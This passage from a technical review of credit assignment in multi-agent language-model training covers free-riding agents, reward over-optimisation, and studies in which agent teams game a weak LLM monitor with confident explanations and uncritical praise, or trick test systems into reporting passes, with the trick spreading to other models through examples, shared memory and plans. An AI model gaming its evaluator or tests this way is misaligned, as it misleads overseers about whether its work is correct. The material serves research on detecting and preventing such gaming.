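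CREDIT trains querying, communication and the use of warnings separately, then optimises them together. Like GEPA, it changes only the model's prompts, not its parameters.

With CREDIT's prompts, Muse and Opus queried at every opportunity, passed on the information and succeeded every time, in the standard game and both changed versions. Smaller models improved but made mistakes later in the process. In the standard game, OLMo-7B's query rate rose from 23.7 per cent under ordinary GEPA to 99.0 per cent under CREDIT, and its team success rate rose from 2.9 to 42.2 per cent. The other models Malenfant tested, Gemma 4B and Qwen3-4B, also passed on more information under CREDIT than under GEPA.

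Individual effort measurably increased, but some of it was wasted. Malenfant checked how often a run with a query scored better than the best matching run without one. For Opus, this was 100 per cent in the standard game, 25 per cent when the unsafe option was unrelated to the visible values, and 0 per cent when the lowest-valued option was unsafe. Opus kept making queries in that last version even though none of them improved the result. CREDIT removed the dependence on a fragile shortcut, but the agents no longer stopped working when the work was useless.

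It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from counterfactual credit, because CREDIT changes the training cases, the scoring and the order of training at once. The matched versions alone would make the visible-value rule fail during training, so ordinary GEPA on those cases, judged by its worst score, might have recovered much of the querying.

### Agents that go quiet during training

In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025, presented at the ICLR 2026 conference), Zhang, Li and colleagues measured a similar loss of effort during reinforcement learning. In the system they studied, ReMA, a planning agent and a reasoning agent take turns on a maths problem. Both use the same model with different instructions, and every turn receives the same credit for the final answer. As training went on, the reasoning agent increasingly left blanks or copied or summarised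 the planner's output, and the planner did nearly all the work.

Their explanation for the laziness is the update rule, not the size of the reward. ReMA divides each run's update by its number of turns so that long conversations don't dominate training. If two successful runs continue from the same point, one for two turns and the other for five, each turn in the shorter run gets a weight of 1/2 and each turn in the longer run gets 1/5. All else equal, the update then reinforces the action that led to the shorter run 2.5 times as strongly. Lazy runs had fewer turns early in training, so the rule favoured laziness.

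The argument is sound for successful runs. Among failed runs, however, the same formula penalizes short ones more than long ones, because a failed run of two turns also gets the larger weight. Zhang and colleagues claim the opposite. The rule therefore discourages short conversations when runs fail. Whether it does so overall depends on how often runs succeed and how long successful and failed runs tend to be.

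This adds another cause to the three at the start of the section. An update rule that divides by the number of turns would distort even a perfectly calculated difference reward for each agent. Checking the training code for such rules takes much less work than estimating counterfactuals.

#### Measuring influence

To measure laziness, Zhang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to one agent's message and recorded how much the model's predictions for the next message changed. The predictions changed very little if the next agent could do without the blocked message. Both agents had substantial influence before training. Under ReMA, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly at first and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew.

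Dr. MAMR removes the division by the number of turns and adds a reward for influence. To measure a message's influence, it deletes the message from the record and calculates how much less likely the actual next message becomes. It averages this over similar messages from other runs so that the result depends less on exact wording. It also rewards the reasoning agent for discarding its earlier work when doing so makes a correct final answer more likely, or a wrong one less likely.

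With Dr. MAMR, both agents' influence rose during training, so it reduced laziness by this measure. But the training reward included influence, which made a rise likely. Unlike a difference reward, influence also doesn't measure whether the team's score would have been lower without the agent's contribution. A reasoning agent can have a lot of influence by confidently misleading the planner, and may have little when it correctly confirms the planner's result. In the running example, a reviewer could gain influence by objecting to good programs if another agent had to respond.

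The accuracy results make it less likely that the agents were only producing output that didn't help. With a model of 7 billion parameters, the average over seven maths benchmarks was 58.4 per cent for Dr. MAMR, 52.0 for ReMA and 55.1 for a single agent trained on its own. With 14 billion parameters, the averages were 62.5, 57.2 and 58.1 respectively. At both sizes, the team beat a single agent only after Zhang and colleagues changed its training.

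They also removed parts of the method one at a time, using the smaller model and four of the benchmarks. Average accuracy was 50.0 per cent with the full method, 45.0 with the division by turns restored, 43.6 without the influence reward, and 47.2 without the reward for discarding earlier work. ReMA averaged 41.0. The influence reward seems to help accuracy, but they don't report how much each part changed the agents' contributions.

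### Accuracy gains without a measure of effort

CCPO, the method that Li and colleagues used to train their Thinker and Solver, comes closest to testing an ordinary difference reward against a shared reward in a team of language models. For each maths problem, the training program runs the pair four times and the Solver alone four times. The Thinker's credit is the result of a joint run minus that of a Solver-only run. CCPO then rescales this credit and limits extreme values.

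The Solver's reward is a weighted mix of the joint result and the result it gets without the Thinker. The joint result gets more weight if the Thinker has helped on average, and less if it has made results worse.

Li and colleagues compared CCPO with a shared reward on four base models, using the update method GRPO. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Base model | MATH500, shared | MATH500, CCPO | AMC23, shared | AMC23, CCPO | Gaokao2023, shared | Gaokao2023, CCPO |
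|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0 | 61.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 | 43.9 | 41.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.8 | 53.4 | 25.0 | 35.0 | 38.7 | 39.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.4 | 77.6 | 57.5 | 45.0 | 57.7 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.0 | 79.4 | 42.5 | 52.5 | 58.7 | 57.4 |

CCPO gained 1.0 to 2.2 points on MATH500, which resembles the training problems. With 500 problems, each score has a standard error of about two points, and Li and colleagues ran each training method only once per model. The swings on AMC23 are larger, but the benchmark has only 40 problems, so the drop from 57.5 to 45.0 is five more wrong answers. With another update method, GSPO, CCPO gained 1.4 points on MATH500 for one model, lost 2.6 for another and lost 0.2 for a mixed pair.

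The two methods also used different amounts of computing. CCPO generates 12 messages and scores eight answers per problem because of its extra Solver runs, while the shared reward needs eight messages and four scored answers. Part of CCPO's small advantage might disappear if the shared-reward team used the same amount of computing by doing more runs.

Li and colleagues tested whether their trained Solvers used the Thinker's work by removing the Thinker. MATH500 accuracy fell from 61.0 to 56.4 per cent for Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 53.4 to 52.0 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 77.6 to 76.0 for Qwen2.5-7B. The Thinkers trained with CCPO therefore contributed something, though not much in the two larger models. They didn't report the same test for the teams trained on a shared reward, whose Thinkers might have contributed less, as the free-riding argument predicts, or just as much.

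Their second method, SEPO, replaces the counterfactual with ratings that the agents give themselves and each other. The ratings can only adjust a reward that mostly depends on whether the answer is right. Under GSPO, SEPO matched or beat CCPO on MATH500 in all three comparisons. Gains of this size may therefore not require extra Solver runs, although an agent could inflate its credit by rating itself highly.

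#### Paying for contributions to a public good

Liang, Qu and colleagues address free-riding more directly in *Everyone Contributes!* (AAMAS 2026). Their three language models work in sequence, each improving on the earlier work. In a classic public goods game, every player receives an equal share of the common result and pays its own costs, so contributing nothing can be a player's best choice. Liang and colleagues add a penalty when the final score misses a target, and a bonus proportional to the agent's own score multiplied by the team's final score.

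Under certain conditions, the game provably has a single equilibrium, in which every agent contributes. One condition is that each agent's equal share of the result, multiplied by a constant the designer chooses, exceeds the highest cost of another unit of effort. Even without the bonus and penalty, this condition removes Holmstrom's free-riding problem for the last agent, whose own score is the team's score. The bonus and penalty matter more for earlier agents, whose work affects the result only through other agents. The bonus rewards them for the quality of their own output, which may not be what helps the next agent most.

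The mechanism Liang and colleagues tested raised accuracy on grade-school maths problems from 79 to 93 per cent when each model saw only the previous model's answer, and from 77 to 96 per cent when it saw all the earlier ones. On general-knowledge questions, the gains in these two settings were six points and one point. They compared teams with and without the whole mechanism, so they didn't separate the effect of the new reward from the effects of training in general. They measured accuracy and the number of tokens used, but not whether any agent had been free-riding before or stopped afterwards.

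Of the four experimental studies in this section, Malenfant's and Zhang and colleagues' measured changes in individual behaviour, but neither compared agents trained on a difference reward with agents trained on a shared one. The CCPO study made that comparison but recorded only accuracy. The missing evidence would be fairly easy to collect in CCPO's setting. A designer could train both kinds of team with the same amount of compute and several random seeds, remove the Thinker from each, and compare how far accuracy falls. An experiment in the next section, which gives the team a weak monitor, includes a more direct test for free-riders.

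## What agent-specific rewards do when the shared reward is flawed

In most of the examples so far, a higher score has meant a better program. With a proxy reward, training can also produce programs that score well but don't work. Changing how the agents share the score doesn't correct the proxy's errors, so any protection has to come from how the agents learn.

### Measuring over-optimisation

To measure over-optimisation, an experimenter needs a true objective that is practical to check thousands of times. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, separately using reinforcement learning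 and best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. For both methods, they tracked the proxy's score and the larger reward model's score.

The true score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues fitted simple formulas for the true score in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from where they started:

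best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

A larger α means more real improvement, and a larger β means that the proxy's errors outweigh that improvement sooner. Under the first formula, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Under the second, it does so at about 2.7 times the peak's distance.

Larger proxies and more labelled pairs gave better true scores. The usual safeguard, a penalty on KL divergence from the starting model, worked like stopping early, because the true score at a given divergence was the same with or without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning increases KL divergence much more than best-of-n sampling does for the same amount of optimisation, so we can't use divergence to tell which of two methods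 has optimised the proxy harder.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes the fall in the true score to strong optimisation pushing a model towards answers unlike those its evaluator was trained on. Random error in the proxy doesn't explain the fall. If the proxy equals the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed, and the noise has half the variance of the true score, then on average two-thirds of any gain in the proxy is real. The true score therefore rises more slowly than the proxy, but on average it still rises.

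One remedy is to retrain the reward model on the policy's latest answers. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds with small models. Over-optimisation shrank with each round, and keeping labels from all earlier rounds worked best, but some over-optimisation remained after the fourth round in every design tested. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) also studied proxies that were retrained during training. A proxy that predicted only a numerical score was over-optimised within 200 steps after every update, while one that also learned from written feedback took longer to be over-optimised.

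More data helps slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved, in a simplified model, that the gain in true reward is at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

σ is the spread of true quality among possible answers, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of labelled comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, extra optimisation can't raise this limit. If the achievable gain is proportional to √log M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the gain by only about 40 per cent. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula using a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the true objective and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion as proxies. The formula fitted well, though plain log M fitted almost as well in several cases. They selected or reweighted sampled answers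 and didn't train a policy.

The damage a flawed proxy does can depend on the optimisation method. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example with five possible outputs, which allows expected rewards to be calculated exactly. The true reward starts at 0.31, and the proxy overrates two rare, poor outputs. As optimisation gets stronger, freely reweighting the outputs raises the true reward to 0.67 and then lowers it to 0.40, while picking the sample with the highest proxy score raises it to 0.68 and then lowers it towards 0.10. A method that can make only limited adjustments finishes at 0.60. But with a second proxy, which overrates a common output, the limited method lowers the true reward to 0.04.

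A credit rule is part of the optimisation method, so it could in principle make a flawed proxy more or less harmful.

### What alignment with a proxy leaves in place

The earlier proof of alignment holds for any score, including a wrong one. So when a difference reward is calculated from a proxy, the action that maximizes an agent's reward is the one that maximizes the proxy, given what its teammates do.

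Suppose a language model, the monitor, scores a coder and a reviewer by reading their conversation and the finished program. The coder either tests its program or writes a confident explanation of it. The reviewer either checks the program or praises it. Hidden tests measure the true objective.

| Coder | Reviewer | Monitor's score | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| tests | checks | 70 | 80% |
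| tests | praises | 65 | 60% |
| explains | checks | 60 | 50% |
| explains | praises | 90 | 30% |

The monitor's score is highest, and the true result worst, when the coder explains instead of testing and the reviewer praises instead of checking. Neither agent has a reason to switch back alone, because the score would fall by 25 points if the coder did and by 30 if the reviewer did. Under a difference reward, the agent that switched would lose the same amount of credit. Calculating the credits more precisely wouldn't help, because they would still be based on the monitor's score.

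*PROVE* (2026) describes a similar problem in a game where language models judge each other's work and are supposed to accept it only on evidence. A judge earns 10 points for a correct verdict. If the work is correct with probability p, accepting it without checking earns 10p on average, and rejecting it earns 10(1 − p). The model in the experiment solved about 86 per cent of its tasks, so these averages were about 8.6 and 1.4 points. Subtracting a valid baseline would leave the 7.2-point difference unchanged. To remove the incentive, the designer has to change the score, for example by rewarding agents for checking the evidence.

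### What a baseline can still change

Testing and checking is also an equilibrium in the table, because the monitor's score would fall from 70 to 60 or 65 if either agent switched alone. The team could settle on this equilibrium or on the one that games the monitor, and a credit rule can affect which it reaches.

The coder gains by explaining only if the reviewer praises in more than about 29 per cent of runs, and the reviewer gains by praising only if the coder explains in more than about 14 per cent. Suppose the coder explains in 20 per cent of runs at first, and the reviewer praises in 20 per cent. Suppose also that each agent has one parameter, the log-odds of its choice, and learns from average updates. The coder then drifts towards testing while the reviewer drifts towards praising. If both learn at the same speed, the coder's rate of explaining drops below 14 per cent before the reviewer's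 rate of praising reaches 29 per cent, so the reviewer turns back to checking and the team settles on the honest arrangement. If the reviewer learns twice as fast, its rate of praising passes 29 per cent first, and the team ends up gaming the monitor.

Many training programs divide credits by their standard deviation, so a credit rule can change these speeds even if it leaves the average update before the division unchanged. In the earlier team of ten agents with independent contributions of equal variance, the shared reward has a standard deviation √10 times that of the difference reward with a fixed default. After the division, the average update from the difference reward is therefore about 3.2 times as large as the one from the shared reward. If the credit rule removes more noise for some agents than for others, it also changes which agents learn fastest.

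Colby and Tumer (2015), in *A Replicator Dynamics Analysis of Difference Evaluation Functions*, studied which starting points lead to which equilibrium under difference rewards, and derived conditions under which these rewards make agents more likely to choose optimal actions. "Optimal" here means optimal under the reward given to the agents, so in the table the optimal arrangement is the one that passes 30 per cent of the tests.

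Baselines can affect the outcome for a single learner too. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) trained a learner to choose among three actions worth 1, 0.7 and 0. They compared two baselines that produce equally noisy updates, one 0.5 above and the other 0.5 below the baseline that gives the least noisy updates. All 15 runs with the higher baseline ended at the best action, but some runs with the lower one got stuck on the action worth 0.7.

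The lower baseline gives even a mediocre action positive credit, so the learner becomes more likely to repeat whatever it tried. The higher baseline makes mediocre actions less likely and keeps the learner exploring. Chung and colleagues also constructed a case in which the least noisy baseline can lead to the wrong action, while a noisier baseline leads to the right action with probability 1. These results may not carry over to the methods that train language models, because they concern natural policy gradients, which take very large steps after rare actions.

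*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) finds that the usual baseline in policy gradient methods, the learner's expected reward, helps mainly by making updates less aggressive, and that the variance can remain unbounded with or without it. Similarly, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that reward shaping, which adds extra rewards along the way, can leave the best policies unchanged but still alter what a learner does when training is limited.

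Less noisy credit gets more optimisation out of the same number of training steps. This improves the true result before the peak in Gao and colleagues' curves and worsens it afterwards. On theory alone, then, counterfactual credit might lead to over-optimisation sooner.

### Three agents and a weak monitor

The most direct experiment, Park's 2026 Stanford course project *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, found the opposite. Three copies of Llama-3.1-8B, each with its own small set of trainable parameters, had up to eight turns in a group chat to discuss a programming problem and submit a program. They were told the chat was private, but a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, read the whole conversation and the program and gave a score from 0 to 1.

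This monitor's score was the only source of reward, and the monitor never saw the tests. A separate program ran the tests and recorded the results without passing them to the agents or the training algorithm. Park compared three ways of turning the monitor's score into rewards:

- Shared reward: every agent received the monitor's full score.
- Counterfactual credit: each agent's credit was the score minus the score after redrawing only that agent's contribution.
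- Individual grades: the monitor also graded each agent's contribution, and each agent received its own grade.

A fourth condition trained one agent working alone. Training used 200 problems and ran for 240 steps, with five random seeds per condition. Park then tested the agents on 50 new problems from a different benchmark, HumanEval+. The main measure was overpayment, the monitor's average score minus the share of programs that passed the hidden tests. Each figure below comes with its standard error across seeds.

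| Condition | Hidden-test pass rate | Monitor's score | Overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.42 ± 0.11 | 0.58 ± 0.12 | 0.16 ± 0.08 |
| Three agents, shared reward | 0.50 ± 0.06 | 0.75 ± 0.02 | 0.25 ± 0.07 |
| Three agents, counterfactual credit | 0.60 ± 0.03 | 0.63 ± 0.03 | 0.03 ± 0.05 |
| Three agents, individual grades | 0.48 ± 0.03 | 0.73 ± 0.01 | 0.25 ± 0.02 |

The team with counterfactual credit solved the most problems, and the monitor gave it a score close to its true pass rate. The other two teams received higher scores from the monitor but solved fewer problems. Park concludes that counterfactual credit is harder to game because it ties an agent's reward to the change the agent causes, whereas individual grades give each agent its own flawed score to exploit.

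#### What the monitor rewarded

The monitor's main mistake was scoring failing programs too high. Across all 1,000 test runs, it gave failing programs an average score of 0.61, not far below the 0.73 it gave programs that passed. It gave a failing program at least 0.5 in 40.5 per cent of the runs, and a correct program less than 0.5 in only 1.3 per cent. Since about half of the programs failed, roughly four out of five failing programs received 0.5 or more.

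In one case, the monitor praised the team's discussion and peer review and gave a score of 0.8 to a program that failed every test. A team could therefore raise its score by presenting its work well, with little risk that the monitor would mark down a correct program. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a similar case in which an agent raised its score from a language-model judge by changing its wording, while its precision in finding defects stayed the same.

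The monitor's scoring errors also affect how to read the overpayment figures. A failing program that scores 0.61 raises average overpayment, but a correct program that scores 0.73 lowers it, because a correct program should score 1. These errors can cancel, leaving an average near zero. If the monitor gave the counterfactual team's correct programs the usual 0.73, it must have given the team's failing programs about 0.48 on average. Those scores were still too high, but the low scores for correct programs offset nearly all of the excess.

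The gap between monitor score and pass rate was 0.22 smaller for the counterfactual team than for the shared-reward team. About 0.12 of this difference came from a lower monitor score and 0.10 from a higher pass rate.

#### Looking for free-riders and coordination

Park also tested whether some agents were free-riding by replacing one trained agent with the original, untrained model. In the three-agent teams, this changed the monitor's score by no more than 0.03. Park takes this as a sign of little free-riding, because no team depended on a single agent.

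The test can't rule out that all three agents are free-riding, because if they all contribute little, replacing any one of them also changes little. The test also used the monitor's score, which barely distinguishes working programs from broken ones. Running the hidden tests after each replacement would be more informative. A second test compared what agents contributed alone and in a team, and found no clear sign that they were deliberately holding back.

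In a third test, Park trained a simple text classifier to predict from a conversation whether its overpayment was in the higher or lower half of the runs. It was right 67 to 74 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Park called this a test for collusion, but the classifier did best on the single agent, which had no one to collude with. This suggests that certain wording is associated with overpayment, whether or not the agents coordinate.

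### How far Park's result supports counterfactual credit

Overpayment differs by 0.22 between counterfactual credit and the shared reward, or about 2.6 standard errors (the standard error is about 0.086). With five seeds per condition, a difference this large would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time if the two rules were equally good. The difference between counterfactual credit and individual grades is clearer, at about 4.1 standard errors.

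The difference in monitor gaming between the team with counterfactual credit and the single agent is only about 1.4 standard errors, so the experiment doesn't show that the team games the monitor less. The difference between the team with a shared reward and the single agent is less than one standard error, so the experiment doesn't show that a shared reward makes a team worse than one agent either. The true pass rate is 0.60 with counterfactual credit and 0.50 with the shared reward, a difference of about 1.5 standard errors. The standard errors reflect variation between training runs, and a different set of 50 problems could shift the results further.

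Between steps 120 and 240, overpayment on the new problems fell from 0.10 to 0.03 under counterfactual credit and from 0.31 to 0.25 under individual grades. The difference between the two conditions therefore grew only from 0.21 to 0.22, though Park also reports that the effect grew with training.

#### Less gaming or less optimisation

The counterfactual team may have gamed the monitor less because its training optimised the monitor's score less. Its final score from the monitor was 0.63, compared with 0.75 under the shared reward. Between steps 120 and 240, its pass rate on the new problems stayed at 0.60 while the gap between the monitor's score and the pass rate shrank by 0.07. The monitor's score, which training was supposed to raise, must therefore have fallen by about 0.07.

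If the shared-reward team differed only in having moved further along a curve like Gao and colleagues', stopping its training earlier might have given the same benefit without any counterfactual runs. We can't tell from the published figures, because Park doesn't report how far each team moved from its starting model or how the untrained team scored on the new problems. A later section describes how to compare credit rules at equal levels of optimisation.

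The counterfactual team's true pass rate on the training problems rose by 0.13, almost as much as the shared-reward team's 0.15, which counts against the idea that the counterfactual team learned very little. It seems to have gained nearly as much real skill on those problems while learning less about how to game the monitor, as Park's interpretation predicts. This could also happen if real improvement comes early in training and gaming comes later, which is the usual pattern in over-optimisation.

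#### Multiplying instead of subtracting

A further problem is that, as Park describes the training rule, each agent's credit multiplies an advantage shared by the whole team. In an ordinary difference reward, the team's score minus the counterfactual score determines the direction of the update. Park's shared advantage is the run's monitor score minus the average for a group of four runs on the same problem, divided by the group's standard deviation.

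Multiplication keeps the sign of the advantage under the shared reward and individual grades, because those numbers are never negative. Counterfactual credit is negative whenever an agent's contribution lowered the score. Suppose a group of runs averages 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.10:

| Run's score | Shared advantage | Agent's credit | Product | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
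| 0.80 | +1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | helpful contribution becomes more likely |
| 0.80 | +1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | harmful contribution becomes less likely |
| 0.60 | −1 | +0.1 | −0.1 | helpful contribution becomes less likely |
| 0.60 | −1 | −0.1 | +0.1 | harmful contribution becomes more likely |

In the last row, the team did badly and the agent made things worse. Both numbers are negative, so their product is positive and training reinforces the bad action. Subtraction alone would give −0.1 and discourage it.

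These errors don't average out over many runs. Suppose each agent's contribution adds to the score independently of its teammates'. One agent's contribution is helpful in 80 per cent of runs and harmful in the rest. If the two kinds differ by one unit, the helpful one is 0.2 above the agent's average and the harmful one is 0.8 below it. Both the advantage and the credit rise and fall with this deviation, so their average product is proportional to its square, which is 0.04 for the helpful contribution and 0.64 for the harmful one. Training then makes the harmful contribution more common until each kind occurs half the time.

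A rule like this wouldn't teach agents to satisfy the monitor, so low overpayment would say little about difference rewards. It would also make the counterfactual team's improvement on the training problems hard to explain. The code may therefore do something other than what Park describes, and inspecting it would be the quickest way to find out. (The counterfactual also holds the other agents' contributions fixed, including later replies to the redrawn one, which causes problems covered in the next section.)

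If the code did use ordinary subtraction, the alignment result would limit how much Park's explanation can account for. Redundant praise in a conversation may add little to the monitor's score, in which case its counterfactual credit would be small. But if the shared reward and the counterfactual credit differ only by a valid baseline, they produce the same average update, so the shared reward doesn't favour redundant praise on average either. Any lasting difference would have to come from noise, update size or the path learning takes.

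Individual grades differ because an agent can raise its own without raising the team's score. Park's warning about them has stronger theoretical support, but overpayment was no higher with individual grades than with the shared reward.

The experiment gives designers a reason to test counterfactual credit against a weak monitor. It covers only one pair of models and one kind of task, and it doesn't separate the effect of the credit rule from that of the amount of optimisation. Until a study separates them, designers shouldn't count on counterfactual credit to prevent gaming.

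### When one agent's reward hacking spreads

An agent can also learn to game a score from its teammates, without any training of its own. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small coding models with an automatic test system that a program could trick into reporting a pass, and the models learned to trick it. The researchers then showed some of these models' programs to other models as examples and gave those other models new problems to solve.

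After seeing ten examples from one of the trained models, Claude Opus 4.7 used a trick to pass in 84.9 per cent of its submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4 per cent and GPT-5.5 in 0.4 per cent. Despite its low rate on the first attempt, GPT-5.5 used a trick in about a quarter of the cases that had failed at first when it received error reports and could try again.

The behaviour also spread through shared memory and written plans. When one of the trained models wrote the plans, coders used tricks on up to 41 per cent of the problems, compared with at most 1 per cent when an ordinary model wrote them. The models receiving the code or plans were not learning from rewards during these tests, so a better credit rule could not have stopped them from using tricks.

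During training, a difference reward could strengthen the planner's contribution to these tricks, because the planner receives the full value of a false pass if the program would have failed the tests without its advice. Code review is a more direct defence. Asking coders to check their own work reduced the number of tricks, as did having another model approve each program, but the reviewing models also rejected some genuine solutions.

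## How agents can gain by lowering their baseline

An agent trained on a difference reward gains as much credit by lowering its baseline ten points as by raising the team's score ten points. It can lower the baseline only if its own actions affect it.

### When an agent has something to gain

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a general test for whether an agent can have an incentive to control some quantity. They draw the decision problem as a diagram whose arrows show what affects what, and prove that the incentive can exist only if a chain of arrows runs from the agent's decision through that quantity to the agent's reward. In one example, a program picks posts for a user and earns a reward for each click. The posts change the user's opinions and the opinions affect the clicks, so the program may have an incentive to change opinions. The designers can remove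 this incentive by rewarding the program for the clicks that a separate model of the user's preferences predicts, because changing the user's opinions then doesn't affect the reward.

A difference reward calculates an agent's credit by subtracting a baseline from the shared objective, so the baseline always affects the credit. An agent can exploit this only if its actions can influence its own baseline.

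An agent can gain this way only if its action affects its baseline, but that effect alone doesn't guarantee a gain. Suppose a designer samples four answers to one request and subtracts the average of all four scores from each. Each answer affects its own baseline, but its credit is exactly three-quarters of what it would be if the baseline were the average of the other three scores, so the update is smaller but has the same direction. Everitt and colleagues also point out that their diagrams can't show how strong an incentive is.

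Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, used the same idea to construct baselines. They list everything that an agent's action at one moment would change, which they call its effect set, and replace all of it with fixed values in the counterfactual. The action then can't change the baseline, so the credit is aligned. For the planner, this would mean blanking the plan, the program and the correction together. The baseline would then be zero, which is safe but removes no noise.

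Researchers who applied the recipe to network routers could only estimate the effect sets, and they left out effects that pass through what other routers observe or learn. The resulting credit was not exactly aligned with the shared objective, but it still worked well. Standard shortest-path routing had a cost per packet up to 32 per cent higher than routing based on this credit. A baseline that agents can still partly influence can therefore be useful.

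#### Incentives and side effects

A baseline can also fall without any agent being rewarded for lowering it. In the earlier example, the coder gradually stops writing error handling because the reviewer always adds it. The reviewer's corrections therefore lower the reviewer's baseline only through the coder's later training. Ordinary policy-gradient training doesn't credit an earlier correction for rewards in later runs, so the fall is a side effect. It could also happen under a shared reward, since the coder loses no reward by leaving the work to the reviewer.

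An ordinary learner therefore has an incentive to lower the baseline only if the fall is included in the number that multiplies the update for the action that caused the fall. Side effects still matter without that incentive, because the team in this example can no longer manage without its reviewer, and the reviewer's higher credit wrongly suggests that its work has improved.

A limited literature search found no documented case of a trained team exploiting its baseline. That search did not look specifically for past-performance baselines, fading solo skills or collusion, so it says little about those. The five paths below follow from how designers calculate credit and are not reports of observed failures. Their numerical examples are invented. (Errors in a learned reward model raise further problems, which the next section covers.)

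### Later replies that stay fixed

Suppose the plan is a file that the finished program can open when it runs. If the planner writes a plain plan, the coder writes a self-contained program that scores 0.8. If the planner fills the plan with settings and lookup tables, the coder writes a program that reads them from the plan and scores 0.7. To calculate the planner's credit, the designer deletes the plan, keeps the program and runs the tests again.

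| Plan | Team score | Score with the plan deleted | Credit, program kept | Credit, later agents re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | +0.05 |
| full of settings | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.05 |

When the counterfactual keeps the program, the planner earns 0.6 for the worse result and nothing for the better one. The plan shaped the program, so the planner has influenced its own baseline. This violates Ben-Gal and Tong's condition that the expected baseline must not depend on the agent's action, because here that baseline is 0.8 after one plan and 0.1 after the other.

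The remedy is to rerun the later agents after changing or removing the plan. If the planner writes each kind of plan half the time, the average score after a redrawn plan is 0.75, which gives the credits in the last column. C3 makes this kind of comparison. Rerunning the coder with no plan would also work, because that coder has never seen the plan. If it scored 0.6 alone, the credits would be 0.2 and 0.1, again in the right order.

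If a planner's credit rises while the team's score stays level or falls, the planner may be lowering its baseline. A designer can check by calculating credit with and without fixed replies for a sample of requests. If the two methods rank the plans differently, the fixed replies are distorting the credit.

Park's experiment with a weak monitor used this kind of comparison: it redrew one agent's contribution but kept the replies to it. Suppose an agent asks its teammates to confirm its approach, and they quote it back. After the redraw, their replies quote a message that is no longer there, and the monitor may give the conversation a lower score because it doesn't make sense. The agent would then earn credit for getting its teammates to reply, whether or not the exchange improved the program. Park's published results don't distinguish this effect from a real contribution.

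### Credits added up over several steps

An agent that acts more than once can lower its later baselines through its earlier actions. Suppose the planner first decides whether to share its notes with the coder and later helps finish the program. If it shares them, the team scores 1, and the coder would have scored 0.9 without the planner's later help. If it withholds them, the team scores 0.8, and the coder would have scored 0 without that help.

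The team receives no reward at the first step. At the second, the planner's difference reward is 0.1 if it shared its notes and 0.8 if it withheld them. A learner that adds up its credits over both steps therefore learns to withhold the notes, which lowers the team's reward by 0.2. In effect, the difference reward penalizes the planner for making its teammate more capable.

The second step's credit is aligned when taken alone. Once the notes are shared or withheld, better help raises the score and the credit equally. The problem comes from adding that credit to the return for the earlier choice. Let rₖ be the team's reward at step k and bₖ the agent's baseline at that step. If the learner treats each difference as a reward, the update for its action at step t uses

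(rₜ − bₜ) + (rₜ₊₁ − bₜ₊₁) + (rₜ₊₂ − bₜ₊₂) + …

The action at step t can't change bₜ, but it can change all the later baselines. On average, this learner maximises the team's total reward minus the sum of its own baselines, so it gains as much from lowering a later baseline by one point as from raising the team's total reward by one point.

The learner can instead add up the team's rewards and subtract only the baseline for the current decision:

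rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + rₜ₊₂ + … − bₜ

The action at step t can't change bₜ, so subtracting bₜ leaves the average update unchanged, as with any valid baseline. The formula contains no later baselines, so the agent gains nothing by lowering them.

For the planner's first decision, the credits are now 1 − b₁ for sharing and 0.8 − b₁ for withholding, so sharing gets 0.2 more credit whatever b₁ is. Suppose the planner shares half the time and has one parameter, the log-odds of sharing. The average gradient estimate for that parameter is +0.05 with this formula and −0.175 with the summed credits.

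A designer can find this problem by reading the training code, without running experiments. The code is vulnerable if it computes future totals from the credits instead of computing them from the team's reward and subtracting the baseline afterwards.

#### Giving the subtraction back

Some learners need a separate reward at every step, and potential-based shaping can provide one without changing what is best to do. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state s, and adds

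γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each move from s to a new state s′. Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. An agent that enters a state with a high potential gains a bonus, then gives it back on leaving.

Extra rewards without this structure have led learners to adopt unintended behavior. *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues, 2014) cites a program that was supposed to ride a simulated bicycle to a destination but rode in circles because it earned a bonus for every step that it stayed balanced.

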